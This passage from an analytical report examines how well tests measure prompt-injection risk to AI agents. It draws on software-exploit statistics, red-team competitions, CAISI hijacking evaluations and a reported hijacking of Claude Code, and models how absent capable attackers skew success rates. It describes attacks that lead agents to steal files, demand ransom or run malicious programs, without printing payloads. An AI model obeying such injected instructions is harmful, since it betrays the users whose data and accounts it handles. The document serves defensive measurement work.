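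The earlier comparison of secrecy and disclosure used an invented 10% monthly chance that a thief who kept an attack secret would lose it. For software flaws, yearly discovery rates of 5.7% to 13.5% amount to only 0.5% to 1.2% a month. The risk that somebody else will find a software flaw therefore gives a thief little reason to disclose it. Using the exploit may carry a greater risk of losing it. None of the researchers whom Ablon and Bogart interviewed thought that a customer's use had exposed one of their exploits, but they seldom knew what their customers did with them.

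### How many flaws attackers use

Attackers use only a small share of published vulnerabilities. The security company VulnCheck found evidence of attacks on 422 of the more than 40,000 published in 2025, according to Miravi's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized*.

VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) lists 495 flaws with new evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2026, including many from earlier years. That equals 1.4% of the number of flaws published in the same six months, down from 2.7% in late 2023. The ratio fell because publication grew much faster than known exploitation.

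These totals vary widely by source. For the same six months, Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) lists 239 exploited flaws and counts 82 on the US government's list, about a sixth of VulnCheck's total.

Google counted 90 zero-days exploited in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. It could attribute 42 of the 2025 cases (The Record, *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows*, 2026). *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) links nine to groups that probably or certainly attack for money, up from five in 2024. Spies and companies that sell surveillance tools account for most of the other attributed cases.

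In one of the criminal cases, attackers were using a flaw in Oracle's business software by 9 August 2025, weeks before a patch existed. In late September, Google began tracking a campaign in which executives at many organisations received emails from senders who claimed to have stolen their data. The case shows that criminals can keep a valuable method secret for weeks while using it on many victims. These attackers had to contact their victims to extort them, but a thief who only wanted to read the data would have had no reason to do so.

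Ransomware gangs also appear to use secret methods. In a report on 2025, VulnCheck (2026) says that 56.4% of the flaws linked to ransomware first became known because attackers were already using them. About a third still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026, so the gangs had working methods that most defenders couldn't examine.

These counts include only detected attacks. Detected browser zero-days fell to a record low in 2025, and Charrier and colleagues offer two explanations: browsers have become harder to attack, and attackers have become better at hiding. They also think their count for routers and similar devices is too low, because most of these devices can't run software that detects intrusions.

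### From publication to attack

VulnCheck's breakdown of the 495 flaws shows how long after publication the first evidence of an attack appeared:

| First evidence of exploitation | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| On or before publication day | 116 | 23% |
| 1 to 31 days later | 75 | 15% |
| 32 days to a year later | 156 | 32% |
| 1 to 2 years later | 56 | 11% |
| 2 to 4 years later | 37 | 7% |
| More than 4 years later | 55 | 11% |

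The median delay fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. But the share of flaws exploited by publication day shows no steady trend. It was 23.6% in 2024 (Garrity, 2026, *State of Exploitation 2026*), rose to about 29% in 2025, and fell back to 23.4%. The true delays are probably shorter than those in the table, because an attacker may have used a flaw for months before anyone noticed.

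AI had not caused an obvious surge in early exploitation by June 2026, and VulnCheck concludes that the danger has been overhyped. About 200 flaws came under attack within a month of publication, much the same as in 2024 and 2025. VulnCheck found evidence of attacks on 14 (1.3%) of 1,061 vulnerabilities that researchers credited to AI-assisted discovery. Anthropic had reported more than 23,000 findings by its models, of which 126 had become published vulnerabilities and one had come under attack.

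The 1.3% figure is weak support for that conclusion because many of these flaws were new, and attacks often start long after a flaw is published. The sample also includes only discoveries that somebody disclosed and credited to AI. It leaves out flaws that criminals find with AI and keep secret, so the figure is little evidence of how much AI helps criminals find flaws. More capable models have also come out since June. Charrier and colleagues expect AI to speed up both finding flaws and writing exploits, while also helping defenders find and patch flaws first.

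### Why the rediscovery rates don't carry over

In software, two reports describe the same vulnerability if one patch fixes both. Prompt injection has no such simple test, because an attacker can reword a payload without limit. Rediscovery will be extremely rare if only identical texts count as the same attack, and almost universal if sharing a general strategy is enough, since competitors keep using the same few strategies.

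A more useful rule would treat two payloads as the same attack if training a model to resist one also made it resist the other. AI companies could apply this rule to the reports they already receive to measure how often attacks are rediscovered, but no rediscovery rate for prompt injection seems to be public under any rule.

The rediscovery rate could be higher for prompt injection than for software. Writing a payload takes less specialised knowledge, and attacks that beat the strongest models often transfer to others, so people testing different products may find the same weakness. The rate could also be lower, because a payload's success depends so much on how well it fits a particular model and situation. The software rates of 5.7% and 12.7% don't show which is true, so using either for prompt injection would be a guess.

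### Shorter lives and cheaper replacements

The average life of 6.9 years almost certainly doesn't apply to prompt injection payloads either. Software makers disabled 10% of BUSBY's exploits by accident when they rewrote code. An AI company can disable payloads the same way when it replaces a model, and large developers now replace models several times a year.

An update can also accidentally help an attacker. One of BUSBY's flaws was unusable in the 32-bit version of a system but became exploitable in the 64-bit version, where it lasted more than five years. A payload that failed on an old model might likewise work on a new one, so developers have reason to rerun old attacks, including failed ones, on each new model.

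A payload's short life matters less if the attacker can replace it quickly. BUSBY's developers took a median of 22 days to turn a known vulnerability into a working exploit, while one winner of Gray Swan's 2025 challenge beat a difficult target after several hours. For a capable attacker, the valuable secret may be how to write new payloads for a given agent. Such an attacker could lose every current payload to an update and have working replacements within days.

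### What a fix achieves

A software patch normally closes a flaw for everyone who installs it. Training a model against an attack usually just makes that attack less likely to work, and no patch removes prompt injection as a class. Reporting a prompt injection attack therefore leads to less certain protection than reporting a software flaw. This is partly a difference of degree, since software makers haven't eliminated whole classes of flaw either. Memory-handling errors, a long-known problem, still accounted for about 35% of the zero-days that Charrier and colleagues counted in 2025.

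Some attacks on software begin years after the flaw is published, partly because users are slow to install patches. AI companies can avoid this delay for the online agents they run, but not for models that people run on their own computers or for agents whose owners have given them too many permissions.

One developer's fix may also leave other products exposed. BUSBY had an exploit for code that another company had copied from a Microsoft product. Microsoft patched its version, but the flaw remained undiscovered in the other product. Prompt injections that transfer between models create the same problem on a larger scale, because training one company's model to resist them doesn't protect its competitors' models.

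### Findings that do carry over

The history of exploits in ordinary software makes it much more plausible that some criminals have secret prompt injection methods. Criminal groups already find or buy zero-days, keep them secret and use them for profit, and they would do the same with prompt injection once it became as profitable. This history doesn't show that they have done so yet, because ordinary exploits still work and are easier to turn into money.

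Publication probably also affects prompt injection in the same direction as it affects ordinary software. Attackers use only a small fraction of published flaws, but they can act quickly on those that suit them, as the thief who copied a public test to attack Cline did. A large number of published prompt injections is therefore poor evidence of a large number of crimes, but publishing even one may be dangerous if a vulnerable agent is still in use.

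Undercounting is likely to be worse for prompt injection than for software exploits, which often leave malicious code or a crashed program for investigators to find. A successful prompt injection may leave nothing that looks like a break-in, as in the earlier email example.

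## How missing attackers change the measured risk

Public tests and the open internet attract different attackers, so attacks on an agent can succeed at different rates in the two settings even if everyone counts correctly. A simple model shows how large the difference can be. In this model, each payload that an agent reads is one attempt.

### Success rates as weighted averages

Divide attackers into an ordinary group and a capable group, with success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂. The field rate is the success rate across all real attempts. It weights each group by its share of those attempts, *f*₁ or *f*₂. The test rate weights the same groups by their shares of the test attempts, *t*₁ and *t*₂:

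field rate = *f*₁*p*₁ + *f*₂*p*₂

test rate = *t*₁*p*₁ + *t*₂*p*₂

Each pair of shares adds up to 1, so the test rate minus the field rate is (*t*₂ − *f*₂)(*p*₂ − *p*₁). This error is zero if the test has the same mix of attackers as the field, or if the two groups succeed equally often. It is large when capable attackers succeed much more often than the rest and their share in the test is far from their share in the field.

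As an invented example, suppose ordinary attackers make 99% of real attempts and succeed 0.1% of the time, while capable attackers make the other 1% and succeed 30% of the time. The overall success rate in the field is then 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 30%, or 0.399%. A test without capable attackers would measure 0.1%, about a quarter of the field rate. A test with skilled volunteers might measure 5%, which is more than twelve times the field rate but only a sixth of the capable attackers' rate. The same test can therefore overstate the risk from ordinary attackers and understate the risk from the most dangerous ones.

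A test can also match the field rate by accident. If skilled volunteers made about 6% of the test attempts and ordinary attackers made the rest, the measured rate would be about 0.4% even if no capable attackers took part.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) describe the problem more generally in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. They treat a success rate as an estimate of a probability defined by the threat model. More attempts make the estimate more precise, but they don't help if the test estimates the wrong probability. In the example, a million more attempts by ordinary attackers would only confirm the 0.1%.

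### From success rates to losses

Success rates count every success equally, but a capable attacker is likely to choose richer victims. Suppose that in 100,000 attempts, ordinary attackers succeed 99 times and cause a loss of one unit each time, while capable attackers succeed 300 times and cause a loss of 100 units each time. The losses are then 99 and 30,000 units, so capable attackers, who are missing from the test, cause about 99.7% of the expected loss.

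That result depends on the invented 1% share. The table shows what happens if capable attackers are rarer:

| Capable attackers' share of attempts | Field rate | Their share of expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.399% | 99.7% |
| 0.1% | 0.130% | 96.8% |
| 0.01% | 0.103% | 75% |
| 0.001% | 0.100% | 23% |
| None | 0.100% | 0% |

In the row for 0.01%, a test of ordinary attackers estimates the field rate almost exactly but misses three-quarters of the loss. Even a perfectly accurate average rate would therefore be a poor guide to the damage. Nobody has measured the share of capable attackers, so we can't tell which row describes the real world.

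Tests can at least report results separately for each kind of harm. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes attacks on an agent built on a 2024 model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with five aims ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The average success rate, which gives the harmless email the same weight as the ransom, was 57%. Attacks to steal files succeeded less often than average, while attacks to run a malicious program succeeded more often.

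### Repeated tries

Attackers can usually try more than once. If each try has an independent 0.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%. An attacker with a payload that works half the time has a 75% chance of succeeding within two tries.

Both rates can be true, as in the earlier example where one draft in 100 works half the time and the others never work. Someone who writes 100 fresh drafts and tries each once has the 39% chance, while someone who sends a single draft 100 times has only about a 1% chance, because that draft is probably useless. The average success rate per try is the same, but repeated tries of one draft aren't independent.

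The same difference matters when an attacker sends one payload to many people. Anthropic warns that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a victim. If 0.5% of attacks succeed on average, a campaign of a thousand emails produces an average of five victims. That could mean about five victims every time, or about 500 from one campaign in 100 and none from the others. In the second case, a company that has seen 50 campaigns fail might easily think it was safe.

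Published results show how poor an assumption independence can be. The table compares the success rates that independence would predict with the ones that testers found:

| Test | Success on one try | Number of tries | Predicted chance of at least one success | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's five aims, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 25 | Almost 100% | 80% |
| Operating a screen, Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
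| Coding, Claude Opus 5, no probes | 2.68% | 200 | 99.6% | 68% |
| Coding, Claude Opus 5, with probes | 0.39% | 200 | 54% | 28% |
| Coding, Claude Sonnet 5, no probes | 0.3% | 200 | 45% | 18% |
| Gray Swan's benchmark, Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 15 | 5.8% | 4.8% |

The second row comes from VentureBeat, and the last four come from Anthropic's September tests. The tests in the coding rows used the earlier version of the automated attacker Shade.

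Assuming that tries are independent overestimates the number of successes in every row because, as with GPT-5.6 Sol, the weaknesses are unevenly spread. In CAISI's test, an attack with only a 10% chance of success per try would have had a 93% chance of succeeding at least once in 25 tries. In most of the cases where every try failed, the attacker must therefore have had almost no chance of success.

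Chouldechova and colleagues found the same effect in an experiment with jailbreaks. They sent 100 harmful requests to two versions of Meta's Llama 2 and varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. The average success rate on one try stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the chance of at least one success in 49 tries rose steadily with temperature. At higher temperatures, fewer requests had practically no chance of success, so more requests eventually worked.

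Treating attempts as independent can also underestimate the number of successes, because an adaptive attacker uses each refusal to improve the next payload. The 39% could therefore be too low for a good attacker and too high for one who keeps making the same mistake.

Even the 75% may be too high. Attacks from the competition that had beaten Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time, but the researchers reran each one only once per model. That result could mean that every attack works half the time, or that half of them always work and the rest never do. In the second case, the chance of success against the same agent would still be 50% after two tries.

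Most failed attempts may also happen where the victim can't see them. Suppose each attempt against the victim's agent has a 2% chance of raising an alarm. An attacker who makes all 100 attempts there has an 87% chance of being detected, while one who practises on a copy and then makes only two attempts against the real agent has a 4% chance. Tests that count every attempt describe the first attacker better than the second.

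### Whether competition rates are an upper bound

Dziemian and colleagues claim that their results are an upper bound. The entrants' inside knowledge did raise the published rates, but including beginners and failed drafts in the average lowered them.

Suppose a finished payload works half the time in the conversation its author prepared for, and a quarter as often in a stranger's mailbox. Capable attackers then succeed 12.5% of the time. Suppose also that ordinary attackers never succeed. The field rate is then 12.5% multiplied by the capable attackers' share of attempts, and it exceeds a published rate only if that share is large enough:

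| Published rate | Share of attempts from capable attackers needed to exceed it |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% | 68% |
| All models, 3.2% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 0.5% | 4% |

Capable attackers probably make less than a quarter of real attempts, since ordinary criminals can send millions of crude payloads. The competition's overall success rate is therefore probably an upper bound on the average success rate of real attacks that use one payload and one turn. This is less certain for models with very low published rates, because a few capable attackers could push the real rate above the published one.

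A capable attacker can succeed more often than the published rates. In this example, such an attacker succeeds 25 times as often as the published rate for Opus 4.5, even after the payload loses three-quarters of its effectiveness. Expected loss may also be higher than these rates imply, because most of it may come from capable attackers. The rates may undercount harmful actions in the competition itself, because most scenarios counted only attacks that both succeeded and stayed hidden.

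Dziemian and colleagues warn against treating the rates as measures of a model's security in actual use, because entrants spread their effort unevenly. It is reasonable to treat the rates as a limit on the average single-turn attack, but a company can't reasonably use a low competition rate to argue that no attacker is likely to do better.

### When nobody succeeds

If each tester independently has a chance *p* of succeeding, the chance that all *n* fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So if all *n* testers fail, the true success rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, a result known as the "rule of three". For example, if 300 testers all fail, we can expect at most about 1% of such people to succeed.

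The rule assumes that the testers are a random sample of the people the conclusion is about. If capable criminals never enter, other people's failures are no evidence about them, however many there are. Even a random sample can miss a small group. With the 464 entrants of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, the rule gives an upper limit of 0.65%, so a kind of attacker who made up one in 200 of the population could have been absent by chance.

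Trajectory Labs, an outside firm, tested Claude Code's auto mode on 72 scenarios and found no successful attacks. Anthropic's announcement, quoted by Willison, says the firm kept the scenarios from Anthropic. That strengthens the test because Anthropic couldn't train its models on them, but it doesn't make the attacks representative of what other people would try. The result puts an upper limit of about 4% on the success rate for attacks like those in the test, and Rehberger then used a different attack.

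The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that Rehberger ran three versions of his attack five times each. The least successful version worked in three of five runs, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Even 15% is far above 4%, so chance can't explain the gap. Rehberger called his results "representative for a motivated attack, but not comprehensive", which is about as much as 15 runs can support. The company told him the feature was working as designed.

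### Why failed attacks cannot prove security

*Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) argues that one successful attack shows a system is insecure, but no observation, including any number of failed attacks, shows that it is secure. A system with no known weakness may have none, or it may have one that nobody has found yet. A claim that a system is secure is also about the future, which a test of past attacks doesn't cover.

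A mathematical proof doesn't remove the problem, because it depends on assumptions about what attackers can do. *SoK* (2024), a review of guarantees in software security, gives the example of seL4, a small operating-system core. Researchers proved that information could move through its storage only as its security policy allowed. Five years later, other researchers discovered Spectre, a processor weakness that let information leak in a way the proof didn't cover.

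Herley's argument counts equally against warnings about hidden attackers. The claim that someone will eventually hijack an agent can't be proved wrong unless it has a deadline, since any period without a hijacking may be too short. Herley says he used a six-character lowercase password at a large online shop for 15 years without trouble. That doesn't show the password was safe, but no such experience could refute the advice against it. He also objects to arguments about a "sufficiently motivated attacker", because whenever an attack fails, someone can reply that the attacker wasn't motivated enough.

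Someone can make the same reply about prompt injection, arguing that if a model withstands every test, the capable attackers must have stayed away, and that if no crimes come to light, they must be good at hiding. No evidence could refute this argument, so it can justify any safeguard, whatever its drawbacks. Herley points out that defenders then keep adding measures and never find a reason to remove one. The result could be an agent that asks for confirmation before every action, and users would soon approve the requests without reading them.

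His remedy is to state the conditions under which a claim would be wrong. For example, the vague claim that capable criminals are missing from the tests could be replaced with a testable prediction that, for agents with payment tools, an audit of 30,000 sessions next year will find at least three successful injections unlike anything in the test archives. Failed attacks are also useful evidence for limited claims, such as that people like these testers will succeed less than 1% of the time with a given number of tries.

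### Overlap between two teams

Another statistical method uses successful attacks to estimate how many nobody has found. Suppose one team finds 60 working attacks on an agent, another finds 50, and 20 are on both lists. The second team found a third of the first team's attacks. If it also found a third of all working attacks, its 50 would be a third of the total, so the total would be 150. The two teams have found 90 different attacks, which leaves 60 that neither has found. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations. They catch, mark and release some animals, then count how many in a second catch are marked.

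The estimate is too low if some attacks are easier to find than others, because both teams will tend to find the easy ones. For example, there could be 30 easy attacks and 180 hard ones. Each team might find 20 of the easy attacks, while one team finds 40 of the hard ones and the other finds 30. If the teams work independently, the expected overlap is still 20, but the true total is 210. Teams that read the same research will also overlap more, while teams that divide the work between them will overlap less, which makes the estimate too high.

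Like rediscovery rates, this estimate depends on which payloads count as the same attack. A strict rule might reduce the overlap from 20 to 5 and raise the estimate to 600, while a loose rule might increase the overlap to 40 and lower the estimate to 75.

Even with perfect matching, the method covers only attacks that teams like these could find. If there were 1,000 more attacks that neither team would ever think of, the two lists would stay the same. The method also can't detect attackers who never take part. It counts attacks rather than attackers, so one person could know all 60 of the missing attacks.

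Comparing a test archive with attacks recovered from real victims would be more useful. If investigators recovered 40 payloads and testers had already found close equivalents of 38, the tests would cover most of what detected criminals do, whereas if testers had found only five, the tests would miss most of it. The comparison would still leave out undetected attacks, but it would include attackers who had never volunteered for a security test.

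### Proof that a system can be broken

Selection bias hardly affects the simplest conclusion from a test, that an attack is possible. One success is enough to show this, whoever achieved it. CAISI notes that entrants in the 2026 competition beat every model at least once. That would still be true if other attackers had taken part. Chouldechova and colleagues criticize success rates but exempt this use of red-teaming, which they call an "existence proof".

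The judge's mistakes can still inflate the measured success rate. If the true rate is 0.1% and the judge wrongly counts 1% of failed attacks as successes, the test will report about 1.1%, and most of the reported successes will be false. A tester could correct this by rerunning the attack and checking what the agent did. To show that the attack threatens real users, the tester would also have to repeat it without information an outsider couldn't get.

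### Comparing two models

Selection bias can reverse a comparison between models. In this invented example, capable attackers again make 1% of attempts and cause 100 times as much damage per success:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate of ordinary attackers | 0.1% | 1% |
| Success rate of capable attackers | 30% | 5% |
| Rate in a test without capable attackers | 0.1% | 1% |
| Field rate | 0.399% | 1.04% |
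| Expected loss in 100,000 attempts | 30,099 units | 5,990 units |

Model A looks ten times safer in the test and has the lower field rate, but it leads to five times the loss. The order of the models in Anthropic's tests changed in a similar way when Gray Swan trained a stronger version of Shade.

The measured risk depends on which attacks are used as well as on who the attackers are. Anthropic reports that models from Gray Swan's competitions usually do worse on the benchmark than models that weren't in them, because entrants had tailored many of the attacks to the competition models. Anthropic therefore stopped reporting results for some older models. This makes the comparison fairer, but no one has tailored attacks to the remaining models to the same extent.

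Some comparisons fail because the numbers measure different things. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study in which one jailbreak method succeeded 89% of the time and another 31%. The first method produced 392 answers to each harmful request and picked the most promising one, while the second produced a single answer. With 392 independent tries, even a request with a 1% chance per try would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. Judges can also be harsher on one model than another. In one of their examples, two systems have the same true rate of 50% and a judge is 80% accurate on both, but the reported rates are 60% and 46% because the judge makes different kinds of mistake on each.

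Comparisons within one competition avoid several of these problems. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, between 130 and 160 people attacked most of the models, and attack success rates weren't clearly higher for models with more attackers. That supports the ranking of the models against attackers like the entrants. A ranking would be even more convincing if it stayed the same for beginners, experts and strong automated attackers given the same number of tries.

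### Whether a defence works

A defence that stops only the kind of attacker tested can still look excellent. In the first example, suppose a filter blocks 90% of ordinary attackers' successful attacks and none of the capable attackers'. A test using only ordinary attackers would show the success rate falling from 0.1% to 0.01%, but the expected loss would fall by only 0.3%.

Testing with weak attacks can make a model seem much more resistant than it is, as an example from CAISI shows. The best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a simulated office. Staff from CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for that model, and the best one succeeded 81% of the time. They developed the attacks on some tasks and measured them on others, so the attacks weren't just fitted to the test. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings.

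Laboratory tests correct for missing attackers mainly by using adaptive attackers. In real use, a company could switch a defence on for a random half of its users and compare the two halves' losses. Both halves would face the same mix of attackers, including any who avoid tests. But Herley calculates that if an attack harms one user in a million each year, a company would have to observe millions of users for several years to detect a difference. Attackers might also move to the unprotected half, which would make the defence look more effective than it would be if everyone had it.

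### Whether risk is falling

An attack success rate can fall because the attackers changed. Suppose experts make a tenth of the attempts in a competition and succeed 10% of the time, while everyone else succeeds 1% of the time. The overall rate is 1.9%. If the experts leave before the next round, it falls to 1%, although the model is as vulnerable as before.

The field rate can mislead in the same way. If ordinary attackers in the first example double their attempts and capable attackers carry on as before, the field rate falls from 0.399% to 0.25%, even though the number of successes rises from 399 to 498.

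Testing old and new models with the same attacks removes this problem. Schneier on Security reports that on Gray Swan's benchmark in July 2026, an attacker succeeded against GPT-5.5 within 15 attempts 20.8% of the time, and that its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did barely better. The success rate against Anthropic's models more than halved between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and a change of entrants can't explain the drop. To show that risk is falling, a developer would also need evidence that skilled people take longer to find new attacks and that victims are losing less.

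### Whether real attacks are rare

Records of real attacks, like phrase searches of the web, pick up crude attacks more readily than skilled ones. If investigators recorded half of the ordinary attackers' successes in the first example and 1% of the capable attackers' successes, capable attackers would account for 75% of all successes but only 6% of the recorded ones.

Sampling potential victims would correct for the missing attackers, but recruiting more volunteers for tests wouldn't. A company could inspect the complete logs of randomly chosen agent sessions, whether or not anyone had complained. By the rule of three, 30,000 sessions without a successful injection would put the rate below about one in 10,000. This limit would cover every kind of attacker, because the sample wouldn't depend on who volunteered to attack.

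The auditors would have to recognise injections, and users would have to accept strangers reading their logs. A simple random sample could also miss attackers who choose their victims carefully. If attackers hijacked the agents of 100 company treasurers among ten million users, an audit of 30,000 users would probably include none of those treasurers. The company would have to separately sample agents that can move large sums or publish software, and inspect a much larger share of their sessions.
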